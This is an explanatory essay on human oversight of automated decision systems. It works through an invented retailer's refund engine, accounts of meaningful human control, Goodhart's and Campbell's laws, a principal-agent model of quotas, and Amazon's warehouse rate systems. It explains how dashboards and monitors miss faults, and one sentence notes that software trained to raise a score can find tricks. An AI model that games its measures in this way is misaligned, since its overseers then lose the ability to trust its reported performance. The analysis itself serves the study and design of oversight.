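# Dashboards, quotas and human oversight of automated decisions

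## What are these controls, and what would make oversight meaningful?

Many organisations now let software make decisions that clerks, dispatchers, traders or case officers used to make one at a time. A retailer's program pays or refuses refunds, a warehouse system assigns and times tasks, and a trading firm's program places orders on an exchange. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or produces the output a decision is mainly based on. One system can make thousands of decisions an hour, far more than the people in charge could read, so they rely on indirect controls: screens that summarise activity, warnings, upper limits, performance targets, and checks on finished cases.

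People's use of these controls is usually called human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its operation or effects. That supervision is meaningful if the person could notice a wrong decision, understand what is wrong with it, and change it in time. How much time they have depends on the business. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund on Monday can pay it on Thursday with an apology, but a share order is much harder to reverse once another trader has filled it.

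### The decision loop

An imaginary online retailer has a refund engine that decides 20,000 claims a day. All the retailer's figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Each claim comes with data such as the order, the price, the customer's history, and perhaps a photograph of the damage. A statistical model uses these data to calculate a score, such as the estimated chance that the claim is false, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. The engine then pays the claim, refuses it, or holds it for a person. It records what it did and what followed, including any complaint. Every so often, staff review the records and move the threshold or retrain the model on newer cases, so the engine handles the next day's claims slightly differently.

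*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This distinction helps identify the fault when something goes wrong, even though all four steps happen within a second in the refund engine. For example, if the score is good but the threshold is badly chosen, the engine will wrongly refuse some refunds, and retraining the model won't fix the problem.

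The record is probably the weakest part of the loop. If the engine refuses an honest claim and the customer gives up, the record shows a refusal and no complaint, just as it would after a correct refusal. Anyone who adjusts the engine using those records will count the mistake as a success.

The average claim is for £40 and the engine pays about 80% of claims, so on a normal day the retailer makes 16,000 refunds, worth £640,000. Five reviewers each work one eight-hour shift. A careful review takes three minutes, so each reviewer can check 160 claims and the team can check 800, or 4% of the day's 20,000 claims. Of those 800, 600 are claims that the engine held because their scores were close to the threshold. The other 200 are a random sample of the 19,400 claims that the engine settled by itself the day before. Customers can appeal against a refusal, and each appeal replaces one sampled case,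 so the sample shrinks when appeals rise, which is when a larger sample would be more useful.

### What each control shows, and what it changes

A dashboard is a screen that summarises the activity of a system or workforce using measures someone has chosen. Different measures would make the same activity look different. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper that objects to the whole vocabulary of "loops", distinguishes information from control and argues that automated monitoring gives people curated information but no control. Someone reading a dashboard can intervene only through something separate from the display, such as a stop button, a settings page or an engineer's phone number.

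An alert shows the reader that a measure has crossed a threshold. The operator can dismiss a soft alert and continue, but not a hard block, which stops the action. Soft alerts leave the decision to an operator who may be too busy to make it well, while hard blocks prevent operators from continuing even when they may have a good reason to.

People use "quota" to mean either a limit on what the system may do, such as the value, volume or speed of its actions, or a target for the performance that management expects from people (or sometimes the system). A limit has no effect until activity comes near it, and then it needs an alert or a hard block to enforce it. A target affects every case, because each one either brings the reviewer closer to her number or holds her up. A manager who says that "quotas keep the engine in check" may mean the payout limit or the reviewers' daily count, but the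 daily count does not restrain the engine.

Post hoc review examines a decision after it has taken effect, through an audit, a sample or an appeal. It happens last of the controls but gives the reviewer the most information, because the reviewer sees the whole file and may know the outcome.

| Control | Setting at the retailer | What a person can see | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
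| Dashboard | Claims decided, share paid, average refund, average time to a decision | The day's totals and averages | Nothing from the screen itself |
| Soft alert | A banner when the day's share paid leaves the range 75–85% | That one average has moved | Whether to look further |
| Limit with a hard block | £700,000 in refunds a day | That payments have stopped | The operations manager can raise the limit; reviewers cannot |
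| Target | 160 cases per reviewer per day | Each reviewer's count | The pace of review, and nothing in the engine |
| Post hoc review | 200 settled claims a day, less one for each appeal | The full file of a single claim | The outcome of that claim, if it is still reversible |

If a software update makes the engine double every refund, the average refund on the dashboard climbs to £80 within the first hour, and anyone who looks will see it. If nobody looks, the hard block stops payments after 8,750 refunds. With claims spread evenly around the clock, that happens shortly after one in the afternoon, by which point the retailer has overpaid by £350,000. Honest customers whose claims come up later in the day get nothing until the manager raises the limit.

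These controls are unlikely to catch a different fault, in which the engine starts to refuse 200 honest claims a day, all for one brand of lamp. The share paid falls from 80% to 79%, well inside the alert's range. Payouts fall by £8,000, further below the limit. The random sample of 200 files will contain about two of these refusals, which gives a reviewer little reason to suspect a pattern. A ceiling on payouts protects the retailer's money but cannot protect customers from wrong refusals, whatever level the retailer sets.

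### In, on and over the loop

A person's role in automated decisions is usually described by position. *The Governance Framework for AI*, from Chartered Accountants Worldwide, explains that a person is "in the loop" if no decision can go ahead without that person's affirmative action. Its example is a doctor who takes suggestions from software and decides on the diagnosis herself. If the retailer tried this for every refund, five people working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have 7.2 seconds for each claim. Giving each claim its three minutes would take 125 reviewers.

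A person "on the loop" watches while the system acts by default, and can step in. The retailer might delay each payment by ten minutes so that a reviewer could cancel it. But about 14 claims a minute would pass through the system, day and night, and no reviewer would be at work for sixteen hours a day.

The operations manager is "over the loop". She sets the engine's threshold and payout limit, and on Monday she reads last week's totals, but she may never open an individual claim.

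Organisations seem to expect to move away from case-by-case approval. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that "in the loop" is the present default, and many expected a move to "on the loop". One, who spoke about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then a gradual release as confidence in the system grows. These expectations don't show that the confidence would be deserved, which depends on the evidence behind it. A year of dashboards showing no problems would be weak evidence, because they would look much the same with or without the lamp fault.

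Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use "in the loop" both for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. These roles affect the output very differently. Baum and Laux propose asking what the person's action causes instead of where the person stands in the process.

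### Gates and switches

On their account, a person's role is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If all five reviewers called in sick, the 600 held claims would wait, so for those claims the reviewers are a gate. The other 19,400 would go through as usual.

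Approval and veto are adjacent levels on an established scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. On that scale the move from 5 to 6 is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, and the refund desk example supports their view. "Pay when a reviewer clicks yes" and "pay in ten minutes unless a reviewer clicks no" could use the same screen and staff, but a distracted reviewer would keep honest customers waiting under the first rule and let false claims through under the second.

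Corrective work can happen at different times, which correspond to the controls above. Someone who watches a dashboard and can step in at once corrects in real time. Baum and Laux's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of warehouse robots through aggregate measures and camera feeds. Someone who reads daily logs or carries out weekly audits corrects periodically, and changes future decisions. Someone who sets limits and permissions beforehand, and revises them in light of what happens, corrects in advance. Only real-time correction can alter a particular decision before it takes effect. It would still count as real-time correction if the retailer held all refunds until the evening and released them after a batch check.

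This slightly overstates the problem for the individual customer, since an appeal on Thursday can still reverse Monday's refusal. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as a form of influence. But reversal works for refunds because paying them late does little harm, and with many other decisions a delay does more.

Baum and Laux draw a stronger conclusion, that oversight proper is always corrective. On their view, a person who must approve every case and does so without exercising judgement (rubber-stamping) is not an overseer, even though every decision needs her approval. Others use the word more broadly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a research seminar in 2025, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that lists approval of outputs alongside monitoring, stop buttons and examination after a complaint as forms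 of human involvement that serve the same aims. The disagreement is partly about what to call oversight. An attentive reviewer who must approve each refund does catch bad ones, whatever she is called. But she sees only one claim at a time, and nothing in that job equips her to ask whether the engine has gone wrong in general.

An organisation can use both. Singapore's guidance for software agents combines limits on what an agent may do with checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

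The same five people do both jobs at the retailer. This arrangement is common, but Baum and Laux see it as a source of trouble. Anyone who helps to run a process all day is badly placed to judge it from outside. They suggest adding a second layer of people who are somewhat independent of the front line, and screens that show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such layers in more detail. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look for trends across many cases and can have the system recalibrated or retrained, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They pass whatever they cannot fix to another layer, and dealing with the lamp fault depends on this last step.

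### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person's position in the causal chain determines what she could do, but Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires more. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know about the risk and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

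People who can only observe lack causal power. So do people who have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. A refund reviewer who can pay a claim that the engine refused has real power over single refusals, but she cannot change the threshold. If she can report a suspicious pattern on a form, her power over the pattern depends entirely on whether someone with access to the threshold reads it. If her only other choice is to halt refunds for the whole company, that is still a real option in the paper's terms, but an unattractive one that few employees would take on the evidence of two lamps.

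There is a little field evidence on this point. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its behaviour. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers then added a filter for choosing conversations, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with fellow tutors, which the tutors liked. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback had an effect. This doubt was largely justified, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before students saw any changes based on it, and the team used it to update the model only once. The study is too small to generalise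 from, but a better interface probably could not have resolved the tutors' doubt when the organisation had chosen to make so little use of their feedback.

An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she can pick it out and whether she interprets it correctly. Oversight of the lamp fault fails at the first of these questions. The retailer's database holds all 200 refusals, but neither the manager's dashboard nor the reviewers' queue brings them together. The manager and reviewers have the necessary knowledge and power between them, but no one person has enough of both, because the manager who can change the threshold sees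 only averages and the reviewers who see real cases cannot change it.

The choice of cases for review also matters. Sterz and colleagues list the preselection of outputs among the things that can help an overseer, and it makes sense for her to spend her time on claims near the threshold. But a claim that the engine gets wrong with high confidence never enters the held queue. If the customer does not appeal, the error can come to light only through the random sample.

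Meaningful oversight also depends on how independent the reviewer's judgement is. If she sees the engine's score before she reads the claim, the score can pull her estimate towards it. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Baum and Laux describe a slower version, in which someone who has worked with a predictive model for a long time comes to see risk the way the model represents it. In their example, an early-warning system has reshaped an intensive-care clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override the system, but her judgement is no longer a fully independent check on it.

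Self-control is partly a matter of character, but Sterz and colleagues' main example concerns the job. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight has failed, however conscientious the person is. The refund desk has the opposite problem, because 160 files at three minutes each leave no spare time in the shift. In both cases, the employer has more control than the employee over whether the self-control condition is met.

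The target can affect the reviewer's intentions. A tricky lamp claim might deserve ten minutes, but spending the extra seven means reviewing two fewer files. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of outputs among the things that undermine oversight. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues think that a duty to explain themselves may make overseers more attentive, but also warn that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand when she doubts she could justify the change. A retailer that requires a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the engine makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

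All of this is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the EU's own data protection authority, similarly calls for oversight in proportion to the risk for individuals and society, with more formal and robust processes where the risk is high. A £40 refund needs less oversight than a dismissal or a loan.

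According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. So if the retailer gave a reviewer seven seconds and only a score, she would lack epistemic access and would not be morally responsible for the bad refusals she approved, even with her name on every one. Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement as one in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, with an illusion of human control.

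### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions concern a person, but an older account covers the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, though they meant the theory to apply more widely. They start by observing that a person can be in the loop without having control, for example by pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on. They derive two necessary conditions for control from the philosophy of moral responsibility.

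Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts had been different, the output should have been different in the right way. Their best illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Something similar could easily explain the lamp refusals. Perhaps most of last year's false lamp claims involved one courier, and the model came to rely on the courier. It would look accurate on last year's data, but it would refuse an honest customer of that courier even if the lamp arrived broken, which is the fact that should decide the claim. Averages will not reveal this as long as the correlation holds. Someone would have to submit the same lamp and the same photograph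 with a different courier and see whether the answer changes.

The reasons can be those of designers, managers or legislators as well as the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. If a retailer wants to save money by refusing doubtful claims, and builds an engine that reliably refuses them, it could have meaningful control over the engine even though the decisions are unfair.

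Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons do not always point to one best action. Suppose a customer of ten years' standing reports her second broken lamp in a month and has no photograph. Her loyalty is a reason to pay, but fairness to customers who do send photographs is a reason not to, and neither clearly outweighs the other. The engine then has no single right answer to track, and a reviewer who overrides it may only be replacing its rule with their own preference. The number of disagreements between reviewers and the engine is therefore not an exact count of errors.

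Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to a person somewhere in the chain of design and use. In Kozlovski's restatement, at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Holding a particular job title does not satisfy this condition. Kozlovski's example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Picking out the safety driver or a software engineer afterwards and calling that person responsible would not be enough. The person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act.

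At the retailer, the operations manager signs the monthly report without knowing how the score is calculated. The engineers know the model but have never read a customer's letter, and the reviewers know the letters. Tracing fails unless at least one of them understands enough of the whole system to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that part of the duty arises well before anything goes wrong. Users should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft, and its designers should make that check possible. A reviewer would therefore ask, before her first shift, what the screen leaves out and who reads the form.

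## Why can every target be met while the purpose is missed?

The retailer wants to pay honest customers and turn away false claims. Nobody can set the refund engine to do this directly, because the database doesn't record whether a customer is honest. Managers instead rely on quantities it does record, such as the share of claims paid, the number of appeals or each reviewer's daily count. A quantity used in place of the thing that matters is called a proxy.

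During the lamp fault, every proxy stayed where the managers wanted it while honest customers went without their money. This can also happen without a fault. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from safety-critical industries and point out that layered controls can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended".

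*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People usually pursue a higher goal through lower ones that are supposed to serve it, such as clearing 160 files a day. That target made sense when somebody worked out that 160 careful reviews fit into a shift. If the files get harder next year, the target will probably stay the same.

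### From a purpose to a number

Suppose the operations manager wants to know how often the engine refuses an honest claim. She can't observe that, so she counts refusals that a reviewer reverses on appeal. Her count leaves out every customer who gives up, and it includes a few refusals that were correct but that a kind reviewer reversed anyway. (A warehouse system that counts the minutes between scans has a similar trouble, since it can't tell idleness from a walk to a distant shelf.)

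Next she sets the alert threshold at 1%, because reversals were 0.9% of claims in last year's worst month. She based it on what was usual at the retailer, without asking what would be acceptable. She might equally have chosen a threshold that gives her staff no more alerts than they can clear. Either way, a colleague who takes over the screen a year later doesn't know the reason for the threshold, sees no alert and concludes that refusals are fair. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for this tendency of managers to treat a measure as though it were the thing it stands for.

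The screen also shows one figure for all claims together, so nobody can see from it who bears the errors.

Then the company ties her bonus to keeping reversals under 1%. There was already a gap between reversals and wrong refusals, but until now she had no reason to want it wider. She can earn the bonus by having the engineers improve the engine, which takes months, but she can also spend an afternoon moving the appeal link to the bottom of a help page so that fewer people appeal.

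### How two different engines show the same 2%

To illustrate the averaging step, suppose the retailer knows exactly how many claims the engine wrongly refuses. At first, it wrongly refuses 2% of every type of claim. After engineers retrain it, it makes fewer wrong refusals for most customers but many more for a group of 1,000, perhaps people who collect from a parcel locker whose scans arrive late.

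| | Claims per day | Wrongly refused at first | Wrongly refused later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers | 19,000 | 380 (2%) | 190 (1%) |
| Locker customers | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 210 (21%) |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 400 (2%) |

The dashboard shows 2% on both days, but a locker customer's chance of a wrong refusal has risen from 2% to more than 20%.

A finance manager who has to set money aside for correcting mistakes needs the 2% figure, but it doesn't show whether the company treats some customers badly. Chin and colleagues list this problem, insufficient granularity, among the ways the sensing part of a control loop fails, along with bias and indicators that lag behind events.

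Splitting the figure by group would reveal the problem, and the retailer's daily sample of 200 files might be large enough. About ten of those files would belong to locker customers. Two or more of them would be wrong refusals on fewer than 2 days in 100 at the old error rate, but on about 65 days in 100 at the new rate. A reviewer who sorts the sampled errors by delivery type could therefore spot the change within days.

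But she has to know to sort by type of delivery. If she instead divides all claims into twenty equal groups and investigates any group with two errors in the day's sample, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three days, even if the engine's error rate is the same for every group.

No auditor supplies the true number of errors, so the dashboard can count only those reversed on appeal. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused locker customers appeals and wins, compared with half of other wrongly refused customers. Before the retraining, the dashboard shows 192 reversals a day, or 0.96% of claims. Afterwards it shows 116, or 0.58%. The manager sees her error rate fall by two fifths, although the engine makes as many mistakes as before and more than half of them now affect locker customers, a small group.

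### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that around 1970 he found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and other quantities such as incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on lending. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the amount of money through interest rates alone.

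The new policy came in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's main measure, which includes deposits that earn interest. Banks were now competing for those deposits, and at times they offered such high rates that a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by depositing a loan. This adds to the money total even though nobody has bought or built anything. Critics blamed lax monetary policy for the breakdown, while Goodhart says only that the change of regime explains a large part of it.

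Goodhart also noticed that similar relationships had failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He summed this up in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, which said that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports later work by Andersen in which targeted measures of money again behaved differently from untargeted ones. This is good evidence for Goodhart's claim, but it doesn't prove that targeting caused the failures, because central banks didn't choose their indicators at random.

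Broad money later misled people in the other direction as well. Around 1980 British ministers centred their economic strategy on it. Goodhart and others at the Bank warned that its link with incomes wasn't reliable enough for this, but ministers wanted to look firm and published exact targets with no caveats. Broad money then jumped by nearly 5% in a single month, and no similar surge in incomes followed. A manager can waste a lot of effort on a missed target when the outcome it was meant to track hasn't changed much.

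At about the same time, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader claim. He argued that the more heavily people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his statement in full.

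Campbell's examples show why he made two claims instead of one. Some American police departments had to keep up their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some he had not committed. This made both the statistics and the sentences wrong. Staff at an employment office held quick, useless interviews when managers counted interviews, and concentrated on the people who were easiest to place when managers counted placements. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

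Most people now know a shorter version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to Strathern. It's easier to remember but too strong, because some measures remain good measures long after they become targets. It helps to know how the others fail.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds, and they say that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. They start with a goal, G, that the person in charge cannot act on directly, and a measure, M, that she uses instead. A Goodhart effect happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse.

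In the *regressional* kind, M is G plus random noise. Suppose the retailer's engineers test fifty versions of the refund engine on a small set of old claims and install the one with the highest score. The winner is probably better than average, and probably also lucky. If luck and quality vary equally between versions and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores ten points above the average is, on average, only five points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it's the easiest kind to correct for, since a Bayesian can discount a high score in advance. I think these views are compatible, because discounting gives the engineers a better forecast but doesn't show which of the top versions was lucky.

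An *extremal* failure occurs when someone pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. When reviewers average ten minutes a file, much of that time may go on slow screens, so reviews are better in the quicker weeks. The manager notices and asks for one-minute reviews. Nobody at the retailer has ever seen a review that fast, and at that speed people stop opening the photographs. Sometimes the cause is a simplified model that was only roughly right within the familiar range, and sometimes the world works differently beyond a certain point. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of failure as especially worrying because it often comes with little or no warning.

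The buried appeal link is a *causal* failure. A low number of appeals is normally a sign of good decisions, because customers who are wrongly refused complain. By making it harder to complain, the manager changes a step between the goal and the measure, so the number of appeals depends less on how good the decisions are. A web designer tidying the help pages could cause the same failure by accident.

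*Adversarial* failures involve someone else with their own goals. A fraudster who works out that the engine hardly checks claims under £50 will split a £120 claim into three. The retailer gave him no incentive to do this, but in other cases the organisation's own incentive creates the problem. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* reports that the authorities in Hanoi under French rule paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. A reviewer with a target of 160 might record one awkward claim as two cases. Software trained to raise a score can also find similar tricks.

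The four often occur together, and identifying them doesn't show how bad the result will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong rather than slightly wrong. Rewarding the highest count would do little damage if reviewers' counts were always within a few files of their useful work. But if one reviewer in a hundred can reach 600 by approving everything unread, the harder the manager searches for high counts, the more likely she is to find that reviewer.

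### Why a stronger reward draws effort away

A reviewer can skip the photographs without being lazy or dishonest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a fairly simple model to show why a sensible employee would behave this way. One of its main examples is a teacher who earns more when pupils do well in tests of basic skills, but who should also teach them to think. The example applies almost unchanged to the refund desk.

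A reviewer puts effort t₁ into clearing files and effort t₂ into care, such as rereading a letter or ringing the courier. Her effort is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the retailer, and C(t₁, t₂) measures how much it tires and bores her. The retailer can't see her care. It sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, such as a run of easy files. It pays her a wage w = β + αx, where β is her fixed pay and α is the reward for each unit of measured output.

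Fixed pay and luck don't depend on what she does, so she chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) as large as possible. She adds effort to clearing files until one more unit would cost her α. She adds care until one more unit would cost her anything at all. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to do a certain amount of work without extra pay, which is why she takes any care in the first place.)

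Now the two tasks draw on the same hours and energy. The more files she clears, the more tiring each unit of care becomes. So when the retailer raises α, t₁ goes up and t₂ goes down.

Here is an invented cost function that makes the point with numbers:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

Because of the term ½t₁t₂, more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. Setting the marginal cost of clearing equal to α and that of care equal to zero gives t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3. With no reward, she puts four units into each task. With α = 3, she puts eight into clearing and two into care. The count on the manager's screen doubles, but the care behind each decision falls by three quarters, because half as much care is spread over twice as many files.

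Whether the retailer should offer the reward depends on what the lost care was worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best α, and the part that decides its sign is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the retailer of one more unit of clearing, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of care. C₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of clearing raises the marginal cost of care, and C₂₂ measures how much an extra unit of care raises it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care lost for each extra unit of clearing, which is one half in my example. So if a unit of care is worth more than twice as much as a unit of clearing, any positive reward for clearing makes the retailer worse off. The rest of the formula only shrinks the reward to allow for luck and for employees' dislike of uncertain pay.

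In an extreme case, an hour of work is equally tiring whatever it is spent on, and a decision made without care is worthless. Any positive reward then drives care to zero, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. That result depends on the assumption that employees do some work willingly. A reviewer who would rather do nothing all day won't ring the courier on a fixed wage either. The model also allows for tasks where work on one makes the other easier, and then a reward for one increases both. For example, writing clear notes might help a reviewer finish sooner and get the facts right.

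The retailer's target can work like a payment per file, though it isn't quite one. If a reviewer gets a warning at 159 files and nothing happens at 160, she has a strong incentive to finish the 160th file and none to do more. In principle she could reach 160 and spend the rest of the day being careful, but reaching 160 already takes her whole shift.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's real-world evidence is about how firms organise work. In the electronics industry, for example, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. That fits their prediction that firms avoid strong individual rewards where measurement is poor, but it doesn't show how much a given quota reduces quality.

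They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, a remedy that needs no new measure. The retailer could give one clerk a target for checking that each claim has an order number and a photograph. The people who judge the claims would then have no daily count to keep up.

### Would better measures close the gap?

The retailer can sometimes solve this problem by measuring better or measuring more things. When a customer returns a lamp, for example, a warehouse inspector can plug it in and see whether it works, usually within a week, and he gains nothing from anybody's daily count. Lamps also break in much the same ways from month to month, so a measure that works now should keep working. If the retailer compares each decision with the inspector's finding and rewards accuracy, it rewards care as well as speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates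 are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms that use them often monitor quality carefully.

Claims for parcels that never arrived are harder to check, because there is no item to test. Suppose the retailer starts to judge reviewers by how many of their refusals other staff reverse on appeal. Reviewers soon realise that no customer appeals against a payment, so they pay every doubtful claim. The manager sees payouts rise and adds a second measure, the average amount each reviewer pays out. The easiest way to do well on both measures is to refuse large claims from customers who seem unlikely to appeal. This leaves the customers least able to stand up for themselves worse off than they were before the retailer introduced either measure.

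Campbell told a similar story about Soviet factories. A nail factory made the largest nails when planners judged it by weight and the smallest when they judged it by the number of items. He thought using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he knew others doubted it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that multiple measures follow similar dynamics. I think this is because somebody eventually has to combine them to decide who gets the bonus, and the combined score is another measure with its own gaps. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make these failures worse, so part of the remedy has to be changing how managers use the numbers.

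The multitask model can be used to test whether a proposed addition would capture some of the effort that now goes unrewarded. An accuracy check on returned lamps would do this, but a second measure of speed would not. If the second speed measure carried a reward, workers would give up even more by taking the time to be careful.

None of this justifies abandoning the numbers. If the retailer dropped its counts and audits and told the five reviewers to use their judgement, one might refuse people with foreign surnames, and another might pay anyone who writes a polite letter. Nobody would find out, because nobody would be comparing their decisions. Counting is also the only way to discover the trouble with the locker customers.

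Managers may also prefer not to know about failures. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms As Experiments*, warned that a government that has committed itself in advance to a reform's success "cannot tolerate learning of failure". An operations manager who has promised the board that the new engine works is in a similar position. A published error rate, even a poor one, at least gives a junior reviewer some evidence to cite when she says the engine doesn't work.

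The fixed wage in the multitask model rules out paying people by a number, but managers can still monitor it. After his statistical relationship broke down, Goodhart would not support a rigid rule for the money supply, but he still saw value in a published forecast that people could compare with events. In the retailer's case, someone would check the files to find out why reversals had risen, and nobody's pay would depend on the answer.

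Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted census figures more than vote counts, although officials guarded the votes far more closely. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs and power, while the census had decided very little. A number can stay accurate because it has no consequences, but then it doesn't protect anyone. Campbell advised evaluating policies and programmes rather than individuals. The retailer could follow this advice by using the daily audit to judge the engine and its threshold, and leaving the audit out of reviewers' appraisals.

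The engineers would still have a stake in the result, so somebody else should probably choose the files. In Campbell's Texarkana case, private contractors earned more when their pupils' test scores rose, and it took an outside evaluator to discover that the contractors had been teaching the answers to particular test questions. At the retailer, the outsider could be someone from another department who picks refusals at random and rings the customers, including those who never appealed.

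## What do rates and idle-time dashboards control in warehouses?

The refund desk is a made-up example, but Amazon's warehouse workers have worked under hourly targets and idle-time counts for years. Labour-board filings, leaked documents, a French inspection and a US Senate inquiry have made many of the company's internal rules public. Amazon is therefore the best-documented case of this kind of control, though its rules may not be typical of other warehouses.

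Much of the detail comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), which Bernie Sanders chaired. Amazon disputes the report's conclusions, but it also reproduces company documents and letters that are useful even to readers who reject those conclusions.

### From a scan to a manager's screen

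In a robotic warehouse, a picker takes an item from a container that a robot has brought to her station, scans it and drops it into a bin. The scan records who handled which item and when. Software can use those times to calculate how many items she handles per hour, how many seconds pass between scans, and when she has stopped scanning.

People at Amazon use "rate" to mean either the number of items per hour the company expects from a worker or the number she achieves. Workers told the committee's staff about expected rates of up to 450 items an hour for picking and 350 for stowing, which means putting items away. Some workers who load small packages into a heat-sealing machine had a rate of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which adds up to 5,400 packages over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

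"Takt time" is a manufacturing term for the pace of production needed to meet customer demand. At Amazon it means the time between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, including trips to the toilet, machine faults and conversations with colleagues. If he normally took ten seconds an item, he would gain three seconds on each one, so he would need 120 items, or 20 minutes of work, to make up for six minutes away.

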